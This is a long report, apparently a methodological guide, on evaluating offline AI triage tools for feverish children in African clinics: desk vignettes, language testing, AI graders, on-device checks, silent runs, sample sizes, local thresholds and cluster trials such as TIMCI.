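In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) started with 7,606 scenarios written by 145 nurses from three Kenyan counties. They obtained usable answers from clinicians to 5,107 of these and sampled 507 of those for scoring. They sampled by subject, so paediatric emergencies, newborn care and child health each contributed 46 cases, however rare they are in practice. A triage test also needs to be sampled this way, because a random sample of clinic visits would contain very few emergencies.

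Both projects discarded incomplete cases. This was reasonable for comparing answers, but a hurried health worker may enter similar cases. A triage test should keep incomplete cases and check that the tool asks for the missing measurement or refers the child.

Cases should also test whether the tool responds to the details that matter. *MamaBench* (2026) contains 217 pairs of expert-written maternal and child cases, each pair differing in a decisive clinical detail. For the feverish two-year-old, one case might read "vomited once this morning" and the other "vomits everything". Only the second should produce an urgent referral. Testers can add pairs that differ only in spelling or word order, where the advice should stay the same.

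Rewordings do not add independent evidence, however. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a project to judge urgency from patients' own messages in Kinyarwanda. Hundreds of millions of tokens (words or word fragments) of general Kinyarwanda text exist, but the project's main constraint was finding 3,000 independently written clinical sentences in the patient's voice.

The correct urgency for each case also needs a source. *KinyaMed* found no instrument, in any language, validated for judging urgency from a patient's free text alone. WHO's emergency triage manual assumes that a health worker has examined the patient. A tool for nurses can follow IMCI for children with recorded signs, but several clinicians need to rate cases without a danger sign independently, before they see the tool's answer.

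Finally, the people who write the test cases should not share them with the people who train the model. Aletheia lacked this separation because its developers generated 18,000 training examples from 50 case templates and drew the evaluation cases from the same templates. They acknowledge that this is the main threat to their accuracy figures, which may partly reflect the model's training on those templates.

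### Testing each language

MAM-AI is meant for a Swahili-speaking setting, but its instructions, guidelines and tests are all in English. Ren withdrew the untested bilingual instructions even though both of the app's models can handle several languages.

The Rwandan results show that language ability can vary widely between models. When Rutunda and colleagues put questions to five server models in Kinyarwanda, the medical model Meditron-70B produced unusable output. The other four scored only 0.15 points lower than in English on a five-point scale. The questions differed between the two languages, with 105 in Kinyarwanda and 401 in English, which could explain some of the gap. Results from server models may also not hold for a model small enough to run on a phone.

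The best evidence on small models in Swahili comes from education. NileAGI, a group that evaluates language models in Swahili, tested eight small models and found sharp differences between models of similar size. It recommends testing Swahili separately in each sector. A ministry therefore cannot assume that a model that handles Swahili school material will also recognise the ways parents in Zanzibar describe a convulsion.

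Translating English test cases will not reveal that problem either, because translators tend to write clean, standard sentences. It is better to record health workers' own speech first and translate it afterwards, as the Rwandan project did. If clinics use two languages, or mix them, the test needs enough emergency cases in each, and the tool should fall back on fixed danger-sign questions in any language where it fails.

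### Scoring the answers and checking the grader

Human grading is slow and expensive. The Rwandan evaluators received $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, Rutunda and colleagues estimate that checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year. Most developers therefore have a second language model grade the answers against a list of criteria for each question.

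Ren checked MAM-AI's grader against physicians before relying on it. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, includes answers that physicians have marked against written criteria. Ren narrowed these to maternal and child health so that users could compare the AI grader's marks with the physicians'. This check is limited because the physicians marked other models' answers, and no clinician has reviewed MAM-AI's own.

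Overall agreement with physicians can be misleading when most answers meet most criteria. In a hypothetical check, physicians and an AI grader mark the same 1,000 criteria:

| | Physicians: met | Physicians: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 880 | 50 | 930 |
| Grader: not met | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with the physicians on 930 criteria, or 93%. But a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree on 90%, and this grader finds only half of the failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 84.4%, so kappa is (93 − 84.4) / (100 − 84.4), or about 0.55, compared with zero for the grader that marks everything as met. For triage, it is more informative to report how many of the failures that the physicians marked were also found by the grader,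 with separate figures for criteria such as "advises urgent referral".

A grader that works for one task can fail at another. Ren tested the same grader on detecting unfaithful answers, and it missed the pass marks Ren had set in advance because it counted refusals and omissions as invented claims. Ren replaced it with two other models, one to flag suspicious answers and one to sort the flagged answers.

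The choice of score matters as much as the choice of grader. Gemma 3n outscored Gemma 4 on HealthBench, which mainly rewarded complete answers, but it also gave more dangerous answers, which Ren found only by counting them separately. A developer choosing between the two by total score would have picked the less safe model.

Human graders can also be unreliable, because they may disagree with one another. Three clinicians rated 150 answers from HelpMum's assistant on five scales, each running from 0 to 4. Okenla and colleagues accepted an answer if its average was at least 3.2 and no reviewer had flagged a critical error, and 147 answers passed. Yet the reviewers hardly agreed on individual ratings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.04 for safety and 0.07 for completeness. One reviewer's completeness ratings averaged 2.63, while the other two averaged 3.97. Nearly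 all the answers received high marks, which lowers agreement scores, but the strict reviewer may also have noticed omissions that the others missed or accepted. Developers should settle such disagreements case by case, at least for the emergencies, before they report an average.

Any confidence figure the tool displays needs its own check. *Aletheia* reports an average gap of 27.5 percentage points between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, with the worst results for critical conditions. Its interface therefore ranks the possible diagnoses instead of presenting probabilities as its main signal. Ren tried to use a score for how well guideline passages matched a question to decide when MAM-AI should ignore them. The score was too weak to use, because it ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

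The main results for the three offline tools show how much depends on the number and origin of the cases:

| Tool | Test | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAM-AI | 312 Kenyan vignettes, AI grader | No confirmed dangerous answers | Below about 1% |
| Aletheia | 10 cases from the training templates | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 8 | 49% to 94% |
| HelpMum's assistant | 150 questions written by in-house doctors, 3 clinicians | 147 answers accepted | 94.3% to 99.3% |

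Aletheia's recommendations for laboratory and other tests also matched the expected set only 20% of the time, though some of the mismatches may have been acceptable alternatives. Two of its developers founded the company that plans to sell it, which is a good reason for someone else to run the next evaluation.

HelpMum's interval is narrow, but it is based on all 150 questions, of which 51 were routine and only 20 concerned emergencies. Even if the assistant had handled all 20 correctly, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as 14%.

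### Repeating the test on the handset

Running thousands of questions on a phone takes days, so Ren did most of the scoring on a server and repeated part of it on a tablet. Both ran 4-bit copies of the model on identical questions, and the same grader scored their answers. On the Kenyan vignettes, the tablet's answers contained 19% of the key facts and the server's contained 18%. The grader marked 19.2% of the tablet's answers and 20.8% of the server's as harmful. This supports scoring on a server, as long as a sample of answers from the phone gives similar results. But the comparison left out the guideline passages, and it used a single expensive tablet with 16 GB of memory.

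The worst device failure appeared only with long inputs. On the tablet's graphics chip, the model produced an endless row of asterisks once the input passed about 5,000 tokens. The chip used 16-bit arithmetic, and the rounding errors grew until the model got stuck. The same text worked on the main processor, which used 32-bit arithmetic. Ren capped the total at 4,096 tokens. A nurse would recognise a row of asterisks as a fault, but a smaller rounding error that changed "refer today" to "return in two days" would look like normal advice. Testers should therefore compare the device's urgency advice with the server's case by case, including on notes close to the length limit.

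Speed also depends on the device. MAM-AI took a median of 43 seconds per answer on the tablet's main processor and 19 seconds on its graphics chip, against a target of one minute. Ren estimates that the cheaper phones likely in Zanzibar are about half as fast, which would push the main processor past the target. The timings also predate the rewritten instructions, which produce longer answers. Answers can take longer in some languages because a phone generates tokens one at a time. In the Rwandan study, answers in Kinyarwanda needed about 30% more tokens than answers in English. Settings also affect speed, and *Aletheia*'s developers cut one step from 79 to 46 seconds on a laptop by running four processing threads instead of eight.

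A phone may also be unable to run the tool at all. Okenla and colleagues tested HelpMum's assistant on an emulated Android phone with 4 GB of memory. Short compatibility checks had succeeded, but under the full workload the system shut down the chosen model while it was loading. A smaller model loaded but did not finish its first answer with guideline passages within ten minutes.

On a real Samsung phone with 6 GB, the assistant answered all nine requests, with a median time of 14.3 seconds. None of the nine used the guideline passages, and nobody rated the answers for clinical quality. The 150 rated answers came from an emulator with about 8 GB, so the 98% acceptance rate and the phone's speed were measured on different set-ups.

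For the feverish-child tool, testers should use the cheapest phone the ministry intends to buy and switch off its connection. They should run every danger-sign case and a sample of the others, then enter cases back to back for several hours to see whether heat or a low battery slows the phone or closes the app. Ren has not measured either effect for MAM-AI.

### What desk tests can rule out

Desk tests are a good way to rule out versions without putting patients at risk. They exposed Gemma 3n's dangerous drug advice, Meditron's failure in Kinyarwanda and the 4 GB phone's lack of memory. A tool that misses "vomits everything" in a plainly written case is not ready for a clinic trial.

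Passing a desk test is much weaker evidence, because a written case already contains the findings. If the case gives a breathing rate of 62, someone has counted the child's breaths, a step that health workers often skip in usual care. The test also cannot show whether the nurse follows the advice, whether the family reaches the hospital or how often the tool raises false alarms among ordinary patients.

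In the Kenyan vignette study, Mwaniki and colleagues had family physicians rate answers from five models and a group of clinicians without knowing who had written them. On agreement with guidelines, the models' average scores ranged from 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5, and the clinicians averaged 2.86. The clinicians wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, and more than half had less than a year's experience. One of the models, MedGemma, is light enough to run on modest hardware, but the researchers accessed all five online rather than on a local device.

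Agweyu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested a language model in live Kenyan clinics and found no significant difference in treatment failure. Their trial compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it addressed a different question from the other study. Still, a large lead on written cases did not guarantee a measurable benefit for patients.

The offline tools have not reached that stage. A funding delay stopped the planned study of MAM-AI with nurse-midwives. Two clinicians on Aletheia's team are trying that tool on cases from their own practice, without a formal protocol, and the team plans a study with at least 500 patients.

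## Measuring accuracy in the clinics that will use it

Once a tool passes its desk tests, evaluators can test it on real patients without affecting their care. In a silent run, the tool assesses each child but hides its advice from staff. Nurses treat the children as usual, and evaluators later compare the hidden advice with what happened to each child. The tool receives only what a nurse entered in a busy clinic, including guesses and blanks, so its errors resemble those it would make in use.

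Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models for assisting community health*, set out a silent run of a connected language model in two Rwandan districts:

1. A community health worker obtains written consent, records the consultation on a phone and treats the patient as usual.
2. The phone uploads the recording to a server, where software transcribes it and translates it from Kinyarwanda into English.
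3. Researchers remove the worker's own decision from the transcript. The model, GPT-4, then decides whether to refer the patient, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan.
4. Three general practitioners read the transcript independently and agree on whether the patient needed referral.
5. The worker checks on the patient on day 5, and again on day 14 if the symptoms have not cleared. The doctors then judge the referral a second time with this information.

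PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) explains that the model's output cannot influence the workers' decisions because they never see it. PATH leads the project and planned a full trial if the run went well. A test of an offline triage tool could follow the same outline, but several steps would need to change.

### Enrolling the sickest patients

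A silent run can easily leave out the patients it most needs to include. Menon and colleagues exclude anyone who requires emergency care, anyone they cannot contact afterwards and anyone unwilling to go to a health centre if referred. The first exclusion is understandable, since seeking consent should not delay emergency care. But it leaves a sample of milder cases, and a tool's accuracy on those patients is little evidence of its accuracy on convulsing children.

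The same loss can happen without any exclusion rule. In *Improving care pathways for children with severe illness*, Desmond, Henrion and colleagues (2024) studied a rule-based triage algorithm on $100 smartphones in eight health centres in Malawi. They suspect that some acutely ill children went straight to a clinician and were never triaged on the phone, but could not count them. The triage system also did not operate after hours.

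For the fever tool, evaluators should enrol every child in the age range who arrives, at any hour the clinic is open. Ethics committees can allow staff to treat an emergency first and ask for consent afterwards. A paper log at the door, with one line per arrival, would show how many children the tool never assessed and how sick they were.

### Capturing what the nurse enters

Recording the consultation, as in Rwanda, spares the health worker extra typing, but a recording contains only what people say aloud. If a child is too drowsy to look up and the worker does not mention it, that sign will be missing for both the model and the doctors who read the transcript. Transcription also adds errors. In the Rwandan study, Kinyarwanda speakers check a random 20% of the recordings, and the limit for errors is 15%. Losing the "not" in "she is not drinking" would barely change the average error rate,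 so a triage study should count errors in danger signs separately.

An offline tool usually works from typed or tapped entries. Asking nurses to enter each patient twice would slow the clinic, and they would probably skip the second entry on busy days. It is better to run the frozen version of the tool on the clinic's own device, in the background of the form nurses already fill in, with its advice hidden. The device should store each entry, the hidden advice and the nurse's decision in the order they happened, because clock times alone are unreliable. Desmond and colleagues left out their data on arrival times because of possible connection problems, phone clocks that reset and entries that staff made later.

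Developers may also find that staff rarely record some inputs. The Malawian app rated 518 children as emergencies, but it recorded slow capillary refill in only one of them and a weak, fast pulse in none. Slow capillary refill was far more common among the severely ill children in the Asian hospitals that Chandna and colleagues studied. The two groups of patients differ, but the more likely explanation is that the Malawian staff, many of whom had 12 weeks of training, did not check.

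Hiding the advice also creates an ethical problem, because a nurse could record a convulsion and send the child home while the advice "refer urgently" stays off the screen. Referral is already the standard of care for such a child, so the danger-sign rule should appear as soon as the nurse has saved a decision. Evaluators can still score that decision. For other hidden alerts, a study doctor could review each day's list and call families back, but this does not work where tablets synchronise only once a week. In those clinics, a study nurse has to check the device before the families leave.

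### Choosing the reference judgement

The Rwandan doctors read the same transcripts as the model. If a child had convulsions but the health worker never asked about them, the doctors and the model could easily give the same wrong answer, that the child may go home.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratings of an AI tool can depend on whether the raters have met the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from an online language model. Neither plan was used in treatment. An on-site physician examined and treated each patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians also rated a sample of the plans from the written notes alone. They preferred the revised plans, but the on-site physicians saw little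 or no improvement. This is probably because the health workers had failed to ask about or write down things that only someone who had met the patient could notice were missing.

The researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection on patients with relevant symptoms, even when the physician had not ordered the test. This let them identify cases that the physicians had also missed. The model's feedback did not significantly increase the share of these conditions that health workers detected.

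This design suits a silent run well because a second examiner protects the patient and provides the reference judgement, but it is expensive. The Nigerian study covered 660 visits, far fewer than a study of rare emergencies needs, so most programmes could afford a second examiner only for a sample of children. The examiner should see the child during the same visit, since a fever may settle after paracetamol and severe malaria can worsen overnight. The examiner also should not know what the nurse or the tool decided.

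For the remaining children, evaluators must rely on outcomes such as death, organ support or admission. Ebbs and colleagues used health-centre admission in their 18-month Ugandan study, in which village health workers took the vital signs after passing a competency exam. Admission is easy to record, but it reflects access to care as well as illness. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* describes an American algorithm that used health spending as a measure of medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Admission could mislead in the same way if the poorest families cannot pay for the journey, because evaluators would count their sick children as healthy.

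Treatment can also make the tool's correct advice to refer look like a false alarm, as when a child with severe pneumonia recovers after getting the right antibiotic. Two clinicians who have not seen the tool's advice should therefore judge each doubtful case from both the examination and the later outcome.

### Tracing the children who go home

Evaluators most easily learn the outcomes of children who reach a hospital, and those tend to be the children whose illness was obvious. This causes verification bias. Suppose a tool rates 10,000 children without showing staff the ratings, and 100 of the children are severely ill. The tool would refer 85 of those 100 and send 15 home, so its sensitivity is 85%. If evaluators find 60 of the 85 in hospital records but only three of the 15, they will calculate a sensitivity of 60 out of 63, or 95%.

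Phone calls and home visits reduce the bias, but the children nobody reaches can still skew the results. Suppose evaluators know the outcome of every child the tool would refer, reach 70% of the 9,400 it would send home, and find ten severe cases among those they reach. They still don't know the outcomes of the other 2,820.

| Assumption about the 2,820 children nobody reached | Severe cases missed | Sensitivity |
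|---|---|---|
| None was severely ill | 10 | 89% |
| As often ill as those reached | 14 | 86% |
| Three times as often ill | 23 | 79% |

The last assumption is plausible, because a family whose child is in hospital or has died may well not answer the phone. The decision to go ahead should be based on a row of such a table that makes a cautious assumption. In the Rwandan protocol, the researchers prompt the workers to complete missing follow-up checks, but consultations that still lack follow-up do not go to the doctors. The analysis in effect treats these lost patients as similar to the rest.

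Someone other than the worker who treated the child should do the follow-up. A worker who sent a child home has a reason to report that all is well, and reports from community health workers were unreliable in the earlier Rwandan trial of ePOCT+. For the fever tool, a study assistant could take two phone numbers at the visit, one of them a neighbour's, and call on days 2 and 7. Someone would then visit the families who had not answered and search the district hospital's register for their names.

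Linking records helps with that search. In Malawi, staff stamped a unique number from the phone into each child's health book, and the researchers used it to match clinic and hospital records. They confirmed that 1,644 of 3,004 referred children (55%) had arrived at the hospital. But they tracked only referrals, so a child who went home without one and reached the hospital two days later would not have counted as missed.

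### Agreement with health workers

Comparing the tool's rating with a health worker's is much cheaper, and many evaluations do only that. The Malawian study is the largest example here. Health workers with little clinical training used the phone to sort children into emergency, priority and queue, and a clinician then rated the same children. The two ratings matched for 81.6% of the 155,931 children who had both.

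| Clinician's rating | Children | Phone tool gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 186 | 123 (66%) |
| Priority | 33,633 | 26,692 (79%) |
| Queue | 122,112 | 100,488 (82%) |
| All | 155,931 | 127,303 (81.6%) |

A tool that put every child in the queue would have agreed with the clinicians on 78.3% of the ratings. The real tool's overall agreement was only slightly higher, though it was far more useful. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.535, usually considered moderate. Overall agreement and kappa both mostly reflect the children who could safely wait. The tool missed 63 of the 186 emergencies the clinicians identified, and the clinicians confirmed only 123 of the 392 it flagged.

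The clinicians' ratings are also a doubtful standard. Before the clinician saw a child, staff had stamped the tool's result in the health book and given the family a red, yellow or green card. Clinicians who knew the result may have followed it, which would inflate agreement. Their ratings also did not closely match their own referrals. They sent 97 of the 186 emergency cases to the hospital, along with 781 children they had rated as fit to queue. Some emergencies may have recovered after treatment in the clinic, and a child can need a hospital without needing to be seen first. Still, a tool that copied these ratings perfectly would have missed many of the children who needed a hospital.

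Measuring a tool by its agreement with health workers can even give a better tool a lower score. If ten of 1,000 feverish children are severely ill and health workers refer only five of those ten, a tool that refers the same five agrees with the workers completely but misses half of the severe cases. A tool that refers all ten agrees with the workers less.

The same caution applies to the "high agreement" with Village Health Teams that Whitehead reports from Uganda. That agreement may also be on a narrower task than triage, since the system is meant for fever surveillance. If the system resembles the malaria-test reader that Medic is adding to its software, a health worker may well be able to judge reliably whether a test strip shows a line, but not whether a child with a negative strip can go home.

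Agreement is still useful as an early warning. If a tool and experienced nurses disagree on half of the children, at least one of them is making many errors. Evaluators can find out which by reading 50 of the disputed cases before they pay for a full silent run.

### How many patients a silent run needs

The number of severely ill children in a study determines how precisely it can measure sensitivity. If *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* the acceptable margin of error, the study needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² severely ill children for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of three percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0009, or about 203. If 1% of children are severely ill, the study must include about 20,300 consultations.

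| Expected sensitivity and margin | Severe cases | Consultations if 1% are severe | Consultations if 0.34% are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% ± 3 points | 203 | 20,300 | 59,700 |
| 95% ± 5 points | 73 | 7,300 | 21,500 |
| 90% ± 5 points | 139 | 13,900 | 40,900 |

The last column uses Chandna and colleagues' estimate of the share of feverish children who become severely ill. At that rate, the most precise study would need as many children as the whole Rwandan trial of ePOCT+. A clinic that sees 40 sick children a day would need about two years to reach even 20,300 children, while ten such clinics would need about ten weeks.

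These are minimum figures. If evaluators cannot trace 30% of the children, they must enrol 29,000 to learn the outcomes of 20,300. Results from the same clinic also tend to be similar, because the same nurse enters the data and the same illnesses circulate, so each extra patient there adds less information. If the intracluster correlation, which measures this similarity, is 0.05 (an assumed but plausible value), a study in 40 clinics needs 259 severe cases instead of 203, and one in 20 clinics needs 392. With ten clinics, no number of patients is enough, because their data can never provide more information than 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent cases. A ministry that can include only a fixed number of consultations should therefore spread them over as many clinics as it can supervise.

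The Rwandan silent run uses 800 consultations from about 80 health workers. Menon and colleagues chose that number to compare how often the model and the workers make appropriate decisions about referral to a health facility. Such referrals are common, and the study can detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. It is too small to show much about how often the model misses rare emergencies. If 1% of the patients were severely ill, there would be eight of them, and a model that referred all eight could still have a true miss rate of up to 31%. There may be fewer than eight, since the study excludes obvious emergencies.

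### Cheaper designs and the errors they introduce

Evaluators can collect severe cases much faster at a referral hospital, where a tenth or more of the patients may be severely ill. But many of the hospital's patients are there because a nurse or parent noticed an obvious sign, and children whose illness everybody overlooked are missing from the sample. Suppose a tool finds 98% of severely ill children who have a danger sign and 60% of those who do not. If 80% of the severe cases at the hospital have a danger sign, the tool's sensitivity there will be 90%. In health centres where only half of the severe cases have one, it will be 79%.

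Hospital staff also measure breathing rates and oxygen levels more carefully than clinic staff do. Evaluators can therefore reject a tool that misses hospital cases, but they should report those cases separately from the clinic total and should not use hospital data to estimate specificity.

Adding clinics speeds up enrolment and reduces the problem of similar results within each clinic. Bias comes from which clinics take part, because those that agree to a study usually have electricity, enough staff and a manager interested in the tool. A ministry can reduce this bias by drawing clinics at random from a list that includes remote ones, and by paying for chargers and an extra worker where needed.

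Stratified sampling reduces the number of children to follow up, but not the number to enrol. Evaluators follow up every child whom the nurse or the tool would refer, plus a random share of the children whom both would send home, and then weight the sampled children to represent the rest. In the earlier example of 10,000 children, if the nurse refers no one beyond the tool's 600, evaluators would follow up those 600 and a fifth of the others, which is 2,480 children instead of 10,000.

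Of the 15 missed cases, the sample would contain about three, each counting for five. The estimate of sensitivity is then 85 / (85 + 15), or 85%, the correct figure. But a sample with one missed case would give 94%, and one with five would give 77%. About once in 28 studies, the sample would contain none, and the estimate would be 100%. Sampling more heavily where misses are likely helps, for example among children who are under one year old, had an abnormal reading or were brought back by a worried mother. Evaluators need to fix the sampling shares in advance and record them, because the weights are calculated from the shares, and without the weights the estimate is biased.

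### Setting the threshold locally

Tuberculosis programmes have been adjusting AI tools to local conditions the longest. Their software scores a chest X-ray, and people who score above a chosen threshold provide sputum for a laboratory test. Since 2021, WHO has recommended such software as an alternative to a human reader for people aged 15 and over, and it has published a toolkit for choosing the threshold locally. According to Gavi, a South African programme that includes AI-assisted X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by December 2024, and similar technology screens people in Zimbabwe's mining communities for silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust.

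Scars from silicosis or earlier tuberculosis can look like active disease, so the same threshold can send far more people without active tuberculosis for testing in a mining town than in a farming village. In this invented example, a programme tests the sputum of all 2,000 adults at both sites, finds 20 with tuberculosis at each, and calculates the results each threshold would have given.

| Threshold | Village: cases found | Village: people sent for sputum test | Mining town: cases found | Mining town: people sent for sputum test |
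|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | 380 | 19 | 900 |
| 50 | 18 | 160 | 18 | 520 |
| 70 | 14 | 60 | 16 | 240 |

If each site can run 250 tests, the village should use a threshold of 50 and the mining town 70. The mining town would then miss four cases instead of two, and a ministry that sees this may decide to buy more tests there. A national threshold of 50 would have hidden the choice between missing more cases and buying more tests, and would have required the mining town to run more than twice as many tests as it could.

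Scores from different products, and sometimes from different versions of one product, are not on the same scale, so a threshold applies only to the version the programme used to choose it. Some groups at a site, such as older people or those with past tuberculosis, may also need a different threshold. With only 20 cases per site, the differences in the table could easily be due to chance, so a real programme would need more cases or have to pool similar sites. It should also check the threshold on new patients, because a threshold that looks best in one sample usually does a little worse in the next.

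The same procedure works for a statistical triage classifier, with hospital beds and families' bus fares in place of sputum tests. The reference is harder to obtain for triage because it depends on tracing children at home, whereas a sputum result is available within days for everyone who can produce a sample. An on-device language model that answers in words has no threshold to adjust. Its developers can make it more cautious only by rewriting its instructions, which creates a new version with unpredictable side effects, as Ren found with MAM-AI. Clinicians can change the cut-offs in a rule-based algorithm, such as the breathing rate that counts as fast, but these often come from national guidelines that a single district should not alter alone.

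### Deciding whether to go ahead

Before the silent run begins, the ministry should write down the result that would allow the next stage, a trial in which staff see the advice. For the fever tool, it could require all of the following:

- Evaluators know the outcome of at least 90% of the children the tool would have sent home.
- The tool meets its limits for missed cases and referrals, even if the untraced children were ill three times as often as the others.
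- Every recorded danger sign produced advice to refer urgently.
- No clinic's results are clearly worse than the limit.

The limit proposed earlier for this tool was a sensitivity of at least 90%, with the lower end of the interval above 80%. A tool that found 63 of 70 severe cases would just meet it. But a tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% would score below 90% almost half the time by chance, so the ministry should either plan a larger study or expect to reject some adequate tools.

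A silent run also records the nurse's decision and the tool's for every child, and the severe cases where they differ deserve a close look. Suppose there are 203 severe cases, and the tool would refer 180 of them while the nurses referred 160.

| | Nurse referred | Nurse sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would refer | 150 | 30 |
| Tool would send home | 10 | 13 |

If nurses follow the tool's advice in every case, they will refer 30 severely ill children they would otherwise have sent home, but send home ten they would have referred, for a net gain of 20. Evaluators should read those ten records before nurses can see the advice. If the ten children share a feature, such as severe malnutrition or an age under six months, the developers can add a rule for it and repeat the run, or the ministry can exclude that group from the tool's task.

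## Testing the effect on patients before wide use

A silent run measures the quality of a tool's advice without showing it to staff. Once staff can see it, even good advice may not help patients, because a nurse may overrule it, a family may refuse to travel to the hospital, or the hospital may have no oxygen. To learn whether patients fare better, evaluators have to compare clinics that use the tool with similar clinics that do not. Nobody has yet run such a trial of an offline AI triage tool. The nearest evidence comes from trials of rule-based algorithms, some of which work offline, and from a trial of a cloud language model in Kenya.

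### Randomising clinics and staging the rollout

Drug trials usually assign each patient to a group at random. This works badly for a tool that guides staff, because a nurse who has followed its prompts all morning will remember some of them when treating a comparison patient in the afternoon. Evaluators therefore randomise whole clinics or individual clinicians in a cluster trial. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* instead randomised individual feverish children, but staff used an electronic algorithm for both groups.

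Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so a cluster trial needs more patients, as a silent run does. If each clinic contributes *m* patients and the intracluster correlation is *ρ*, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. The size of this increase depends on the outcome. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomised 40 Tanzanian health facilities to usual care or to ePOCT+, the rule-based algorithm that nurses also used in the Rwandan trial. For antibiotic prescribing, *ρ* was 0.3 because some facilities prescribed far more readily than others. The 17,205 usual-care consultations therefore held about as much information as 66 independent ones. For recovery, *ρ* was 0.004, and 14,363 children were equivalent to about 3,700 independent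 ones.

Ministries usually introduce a tool in stages, so they can turn the rollout into a trial by randomly choosing the order in which clinics start using it. In this stepped-wedge design, which researchers used for the rule-based tool in Burkina Faso, all clinics start with usual care and switch to the tool in groups. With 40 clinics, ten might switch after three months and ten more every three months after that. In month five, evaluators could compare the first ten clinics with the 30 still waiting, and also with those ten clinics' own results from the first three months.

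Comparison with the waiting clinics helps evaluators separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. If the first group switches just before the rains, malaria will bring in more severely ill children, and evaluators who only compared results before and after the switch would blame the tool. Drawing lots for the order matters because managers who choose it tend to start with the best-staffed clinics. Staging also limits harm because if something goes wrong in the first ten clinics, the other 30 have not yet started. However, researchers must follow up patients in every clinic for months before that clinic gets the tool.

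### TIMCI: more referrals but no fewer severe complications

TIMCI (Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness) is the largest trial of pulse oximetry in primary care, with or without a rule-based algorithm. Beynon and colleagues randomised 172 government facilities. In Uttar Pradesh, India, 53 facilities received oximeters and 53 continued with usual care. In Tanzania, 21 received oximeters, 24 received oximeters and the algorithm, and 21 continued with usual care. The researchers had planned to test the algorithm in India too, but a pilot showed that it first needed substantial adaptation.

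The researchers enrolled 157,677 sick children under five and asked caregivers about them a week later. They expected the tools to reduce severe complications, defined as death, admission to hospital more than 24 hours after the visit, or admission without a referral. They also expected more children to be admitted promptly after a referral. Staff with the new tools made urgent referrals two to four times as often, although such referrals remained rare. Prompt admissions did not rise significantly, and severe complications did not fall.

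| Severe complications within 7 days | Usual care | Oximeter | Oximeter and algorithm (Tanzania only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants aged 1–59 days | 16 (0.5%) | 27 (0.7%) | 21 (0.9%) |
| Children aged 2–59 months | 77 (0.1%) | 143 (0.3%) | 128 (0.3%) |

Among the older children, the increase with oximeters alone was about one complication per 1,000 children and just reached statistical significance. The other differences could easily be due to chance.

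The trial had much less power than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for severe complications in 1.1% of children and wanted to detect a 30% fall. At that rate, the 54,318 older children in the usual-care facilities would have had about 600 severe complications, but the researchers recorded 77, or 0.14%. They think the sickest children may have gone straight to hospital, many families brought children with mild illness, and research staff may have failed to enrol some severely ill children.

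The small increase in complications may still be real. Beynon and colleagues suggest that when staff recognised a severe illness, they sometimes gave the child the single dose meant to protect them on the way to hospital, but the child never went. A health worker who missed the severity might have sent the same child home with a full course of tablets. A normal oxygen reading may also have reassured staff about children with other severe signs.

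Some of the increase could instead be due to incomplete records. If a caregiver declined a referral and the nurse did not write it down, a later admission would count as unreferred, and this would happen more often where staff referred more children. The researchers did not observe consultations, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Ministries should take the single-dose explanation seriously, because a more sensitive triage tool would leave more children with only a single dose. A tool that recommends referral should therefore also show the nurse what to do if the family cannot go, including which full treatment to give and when to check on the child.

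### How few referred children reach a hospital

TIMCI's best evidence on why detection did not help comes from the children with an oxygen level below 90%, for whom the guidelines advised urgent referral. These are the figures for children aged 2 to 59 months:

| | India, oximeter | Tanzania, oximeter | Tanzania, oximeter and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen recorded | 79 | 91 | 93 |
| Referred urgently | 14 | 16 | 46 |
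| Reached a hospital | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Admitted | 1 | 3 | 8 |

In Tanzania, staff referred 49% of children with low oxygen when they had the algorithm and 18% when they had only the oximeter. But fewer than one in ten of the children with low oxygen in the algorithm group reached a hospital. Across the three groups, the researchers found a hospital record of oxygen treatment for one of the 76 referred children.

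The TIMCI project also covered Kenya and Senegal, where *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Langet, Faye and colleagues, 2025) compared 39 facilities before and after they received oximeters and a rule-based algorithm. Among 50,580 children, antibiotic prescribing fell by about 22 percentage points in those aged two months and over, and caregivers reported recovery at least as often as before. Urgent referrals stayed at about 0.4%. Staff referred 34 of the 269 children whose oxygen reading was low enough to require referral, and eight are known to have reached a hospital.

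The result on referrals is hard to interpret because this study had no clinics still waiting for the tool to serve as a comparison. Two weeks after the tool's introduction, health workers in Senegal began a strike that lasted until the study ended. The patients also changed, with caregivers reporting a danger sign in 12% of children before the introduction and 7% afterwards. Either the strike or the change in patients could have hidden an increase in referrals.

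Referral completion was low in all the large trials that measured it, with or without a tool.

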